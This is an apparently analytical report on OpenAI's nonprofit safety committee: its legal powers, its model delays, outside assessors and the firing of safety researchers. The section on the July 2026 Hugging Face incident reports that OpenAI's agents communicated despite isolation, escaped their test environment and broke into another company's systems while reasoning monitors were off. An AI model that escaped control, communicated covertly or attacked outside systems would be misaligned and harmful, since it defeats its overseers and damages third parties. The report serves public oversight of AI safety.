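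Jennings told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom" when the public interest required it. Not For Private Gain argued that the attorneys general could, in principle, step in if the committee let OpenAI release a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

Such a case would be difficult to prove, because a committee member would rarely admit to putting revenue first, and two careful people can disagree about whether a model is safe enough. The regular meetings don't have to include the Safety and Security Committee, and the California memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to report the committee's individual decisions. Not For Private Gain therefore wanted the attorneys general to require written records, made at the time of each important decision, showing that the committee had considered only the mission.

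Shareholders may also be able to sue the company's directors on its behalf for neglecting safety. Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that the mission-only rule would make such suits easier. Shareholders would need at least 2% of the shares, worth about $17 billion at the $852 billion valuation reported in June 2026. If the company went public, the threshold would be 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is lower, so far more investors could sue. But Whitmer knew of no reported case in which shareholders had enforced a public benefit corporation's mission.

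### Did the nonprofit keep real control?

OpenAI's position is that the committee was a sufficient safeguard. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) wrote that the nonprofit "remains in control" and that the new structure has the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry, though he did not compare it with any other company's. He also acknowledged that OpenAI had made several changes after talking to the attorneys general, and said these changes left OpenAI and the public better off.

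The attorneys general also defended the result. Jennings called the committee "a critical decision maker" in the Delaware Department of Justice's announcement, and said OpenAI had committed to a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security." In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said his office had secured concessions to ensure safety would be prioritized.

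Whitmer's support carries more weight than theirs, because he had fought the original plan and had no deal of his own to defend. He thought the nonprofit had kept substantial control where it mattered most, since it could appoint the company's directors and block unsafe releases. Under the California memorandum, the company must also provide the staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what those are. Whitmer expected this could give the committee access to OpenAI's employees, models and computing power.

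He was sure the outcome was better than the December plan. He also thought it reasonable to argue that it improved on the old structure, since the nonprofit had rarely seemed to use its full control and the attorneys general were now watching. But he called it "just a bad deal" compared with what OpenAI should have been. He also worried that four part-time directors, most of them also on the company's board, might not be willing to block a product worth billions.

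Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, rejected the deal outright. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, sent before the restructuring, urged the attorneys general to refuse a plan that would give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake, and argued that OpenAI had clearly been operating as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023. When the deal closed, the group's Robert Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory," because there was "no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the for-profit."

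Weissman's claim is a little too strong. The nonprofit's board did remove Altman in 2023, and Kolter later testified that the committee had formally asked for two model delays. His broader point is harder to dismiss, because the old board had far more power than the committee has now and still could not make Altman's removal last. The committee has enough authority under the agreements to stop a dangerous release, but the agreements cannot guarantee that its members will use it.

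## Has the committee worked in practice, and can outsiders tell?

The committee has used its authority at least twice. On 12 May 2026, Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich insiders. Not For Private Gain quotes his testimony from the transcript, where he said that on two occasions "we sort of formally requested a delay of models." He said the committee had many other times asked for more information before final review, which also ended up delaying models, and that it had met no pushback.

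Kolter gave this evidence under oath, which makes it more reliable than a company announcement. It partly addresses Whitmer's worry that part-time directors might be unwilling to delay a valuable product. His mention of a "final review" suggests that the committee examines at least some models before release, even though the Preparedness Framework does not require a committee vote.

Six months earlier, Kolter had declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). He confirmed only that it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met." The two statements are consistent, and the delays could have come before or after the interview. But if Kolter could give the number in open court, it is hard to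 see why OpenAI could not have published it.

Outsiders still don't know which models the committee delayed, when, for how long or why. The reasons matter because Kolter sees the committee's job broadly. He told O'Brien that it includes chatbots' effects on mental health as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Two delays could mean that the committee stopped two dangerous products, or that it twice asked for another week of testing.

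The lack of pushback is also ambiguous, since managers may respect the committee's judgment, or the committee may have asked only for delays they were happy to accept. Kolter spoke of requesting delays, not ordering them, so his testimony doesn't show what would happen if OpenAI's leadership refused.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models left the company's test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved around 700 agents.

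OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice that something was wrong. Not For Private Gain assembled the sequence of events from press reports and OpenAI's disclosures.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another were exchanging messages by this date. A team noticed as early as May but did not understand the significance. |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required." |
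| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server, which OpenAI then repaired. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack. |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. |

OpenAI took a week to realize its own models were behind the attack, by which time Hugging Face had already gone public. It later acknowledged that the monitors it uses to check models' written reasoning for signs of trouble had not been running on these evaluations. One employee said that "related incidents have been happening for a while." Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organizations' systems, but Not For Private Gain considered OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious.

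California has since sued both the nonprofit and the company. Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped, and that the attack was entirely foreseeable. The allegations treat the nonprofit and the company together as "OpenAI."

Managers may never have told the committee about the warnings, or the committee may have known about them and decided not to act, or it may have asked for changes that didn't work.

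The timeline is most consistent with the committee not knowing. The people who saw the agents' messages in May did not understand them, and the responders in June did not think the problem was serious enough to stop the evaluation. Staff are unlikely to brief directors on a problem they consider minor. The committee also could not have heard about the attack itself before the company discovered it. But if related incidents had been happening for a while, there were more chances for someone to tell the committee.

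In September, Not For Private Gain had OpenAI's technical report on the incident and an outside investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research to draw on, but wrote that it did not know whether the committee had played any role or had heard about earlier failures to contain models. Better records may emerge from California's lawsuit or from the Federal Trade Commission, which demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

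The remedy depends on the answer. If managers did not tell the committee, OpenAI needs firm rules about which incidents staff must report to it. If members knew and did nothing, the problem is their judgment or willingness to intervene. If they tried to intervene and failed, they may need more staff or clearer authority over internal testing, where it is uncertain how far their right of approval extends.

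Not knowing would only partly excuse the committee. Its job is to oversee OpenAI's safety processes, and one of the most basic is making sure bad news reaches the people in charge.

### Staff and rules

In November 2025, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told O'Brien in an interview that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's committee, particularly if it could hire staff. He thought the new commitments could be a big deal or "just be the words on paper." In September 2026, he was one of five people from Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology who signed Not For Private Gain's assessment of OpenAI's performance.

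They rated OpenAI compliant on the committee's power to halt releases because of Kolter's testimony, but "potentially noncompliant" on its duty to give the nonprofit adequate staff and resources. They found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, and the committee consisted entirely of part-time board members. The nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only in March, mostly for grantmaking and general operations, and still had no chief executive.

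At the trial, Taylor described the company as "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a grantmaking organization. Not For Private Gain said this ignored the nonprofit's duty to oversee safety. Taylor was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had its own safety researchers, so he may not have meant to describe its whole role. Still, it was an odd answer from the chair of both boards, given the importance the attorneys general had placed on the committee.

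Kolter testified at the trial that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI (Lopatto and Field, 2026), and the committee can talk to some of them. These employees can run tests and explain the results, but they work for the managers whom the committee oversees and may hesitate to tell a director that their boss is wrong. Even two or three analysts who answered only to the committee could read incident reports and follow up on problems between meetings. Christiano's arrival after the assessment usefully gave the committee another expert member, but it did not provide that kind of staff.

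Not For Private Gain also criticized the Preparedness Framework, the rules the committee checks models against. OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year but had not updated it since April 2025. The framework did not mention that OpenAI now had two boards, or that the committee could require the company to reduce risks. It also left the safeguards for models at the Critical threshold to be specified when OpenAI was close to building one. OpenAI still had not written them by the time Astra reached that threshold, and the group said the company was improvising.

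The missing update does not by itself prove that OpenAI broke its promise to review the document, because a review may not lead to changes. The missing Critical safeguards are more serious, because OpenAI had said it would write them before it needed them. The committee may bear some of the responsibility, since it was supposed to approve OpenAI's safety framework under the changes of September 2024.

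Not For Private Gain suspected that OpenAI was also backing away from its older commitments, because its newer *Frontier Governance Framework* is narrower. For example, it says OpenAI "may" seek outside input on evaluations, and it largely leaves out models that OpenAI uses only internally. When OpenAI published the newer document, it said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law.

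### What directors hear

Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who removed Altman in 2023, testified at the same trial in a recorded deposition that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site.

McCauley's testimony shows how a nonprofit board with full legal control can lose confidence in its main source of information. She left the board six months before the committee existed, so her testimony cannot show that managers have misled committee members. D'Angelo served on the board with her, so at least one committee member has good reason to check what managers tell him.

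Another witness, former OpenAI safety employee Rosie Campbell, testified that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. That criticism applies less to today's committee, since Kolter and Christiano are both safety specialists.

The regular contact with safety and security staff that OpenAI promised in 2024 gives the committee another way to find things out. If a manager leaves something out of a briefing, an engineer might mention it. But that works only if the committee meets an engineer who knows about the issue and feels free to speak.

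### OpenAI's response to the incident

OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation into the Hugging Face attack. Not For Private Gain thought this was appropriate but doubted the committee had the resources to do it well. A thorough investigation would also have to cover what the committee knew before the attack, so its members were overseeing an inquiry partly into their own performance.

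The August training pause was a more concrete response. Not For Private Gain credited OpenAI for it, but pointed out that the company was updating its safeguards after a serious incident, when the framework was supposed to provide them beforehand.

The group described the pause as the company's decision. Knowing whether the committee asked for it would help, because such a request would be strong evidence that the committee's authority extends to training. If managers acted on their own, the pause is to their credit, but we learn little about the committee from it.

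The committee's part in Astra's release is just as hard to judge. OpenAI's public summaries of the safety work don't mention a review by the committee, though Kolter's testimony suggests that such reviews are normal. The press had reported that Astra used a technique that improved performance but made the model harder to monitor. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI researcher, later confirmed that models of Astra's class had become harder to monitor through their written reasoning, and said he had worked on finding the cause. A safety committee should have a view on such a trade-off, especially weeks after a monitoring failure, but the public can't know whether this one did.

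### The outside assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced that four outside organizations would send staff to examine its safety work from the inside. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the longer extracts from OpenAI's announcement collected in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

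| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) so far | METR sets its own priorities within the access OpenAI agrees to |
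| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests catch behavior such as deception and manipulation | Six weeks on site, with findings for the company and the public |

The assessors could help with the committee's biggest weakness, its dependence on information from inside OpenAI. They can look at unreleased models and training records, which outsiders normally don't see. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable. If OpenAI restricts the work, Apollo can explain publicly how that affects its conclusions.

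Critics object that the program gives assessors less access than Altman promised. On 12 September, he pledged to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, but OpenAI is giving the assessors only what it agrees each project needs. On the day the program was announced, Altman said that outside opinions on safety would become "increasingly important and valuable." Mowshowitz welcomed the program and its choice of partners, and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do it. But he thought it clearly fell short of Altman's pledge, and that Goodfire's part looked much like contract work for OpenAI. Many safety researchers also considered the program far weaker than promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

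According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), OpenAI narrowed the pilot, so Apollo may be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

The committee's role in the program is unclear. The program would strengthen the committee most if members could choose what the assessors examine and hear the findings directly. If the assessors deal only with management, the committee can still read the published reports, but it will learn little more from them than anyone else does.

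### The fired researchers' letter

In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, sent the committee a letter titled *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They said they were writing to the committee because it held "oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI." They also sent the letter to the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council.

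Tomek Korbak, who was the technical contact for METR, and Mikita Balesni had both worked on the Hugging Face investigation, which the committee was supposed to be overseeing. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team. They warned that their abrupt firings had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. They asked OpenAI to bring in outside auditors as promised, ensure its models can still be monitored, and set clear rules for how employees may work with other safety organizations.

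OpenAI replied publicly the next day. It said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the company also denied firing them for raising safety concerns.

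OpenAI and the three employees it fired disagree about why. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said she was told she was fired over her access to an executive's email, which she had been given for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove. All three denied leaking the story about Astra to the press. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics and did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

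Without those specifics, outsiders cannot judge whether the firings were fair. A company can have good reasons to dismiss people who mishandle confidential information, and privacy can limit what it says about them. But the committee did not have to rely on the company's account. It had an obvious reason to find out why two people who had worked on an investigation it oversaw were fired, and whether others were now afraid to talk.

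The committee does not appear to have answered the letter publicly, though it may have replied privately or looked into the matter. Korbak and colleagues had also feared that OpenAI would use the firings to end its work with METR, but METR became one of the four assessors a month later. They had a related fear that OpenAI would give outside auditors much less access, which is closer to what the program's critics now complain about.

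### The annual report

The restructuring agreements require the company to publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission. Not For Private Gain expected the first around the anniversary of the restructuring, in late October 2026. OpenAI had not published one by early September, and none appears to have come out by early December.

Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the report to explain when and how the committee had delayed models or required safeguards, what part it played in the decisions before the Hugging Face attack, and how it learned of earlier incidents. The group also wanted figures for the committee's funding, staff and access to OpenAI's technology, so that outsiders could track them from year to year.

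OpenAI could answer much of this without exposing security secrets or private discussions. For example, after releasing a delayed model, it could name the model, say how long the delay lasted and describe the concern in general terms. But the agreements make the company responsible for the report, so even a detailed one would be management's account of the committee that oversees it, unless the members wrote the part about the committee themselves.
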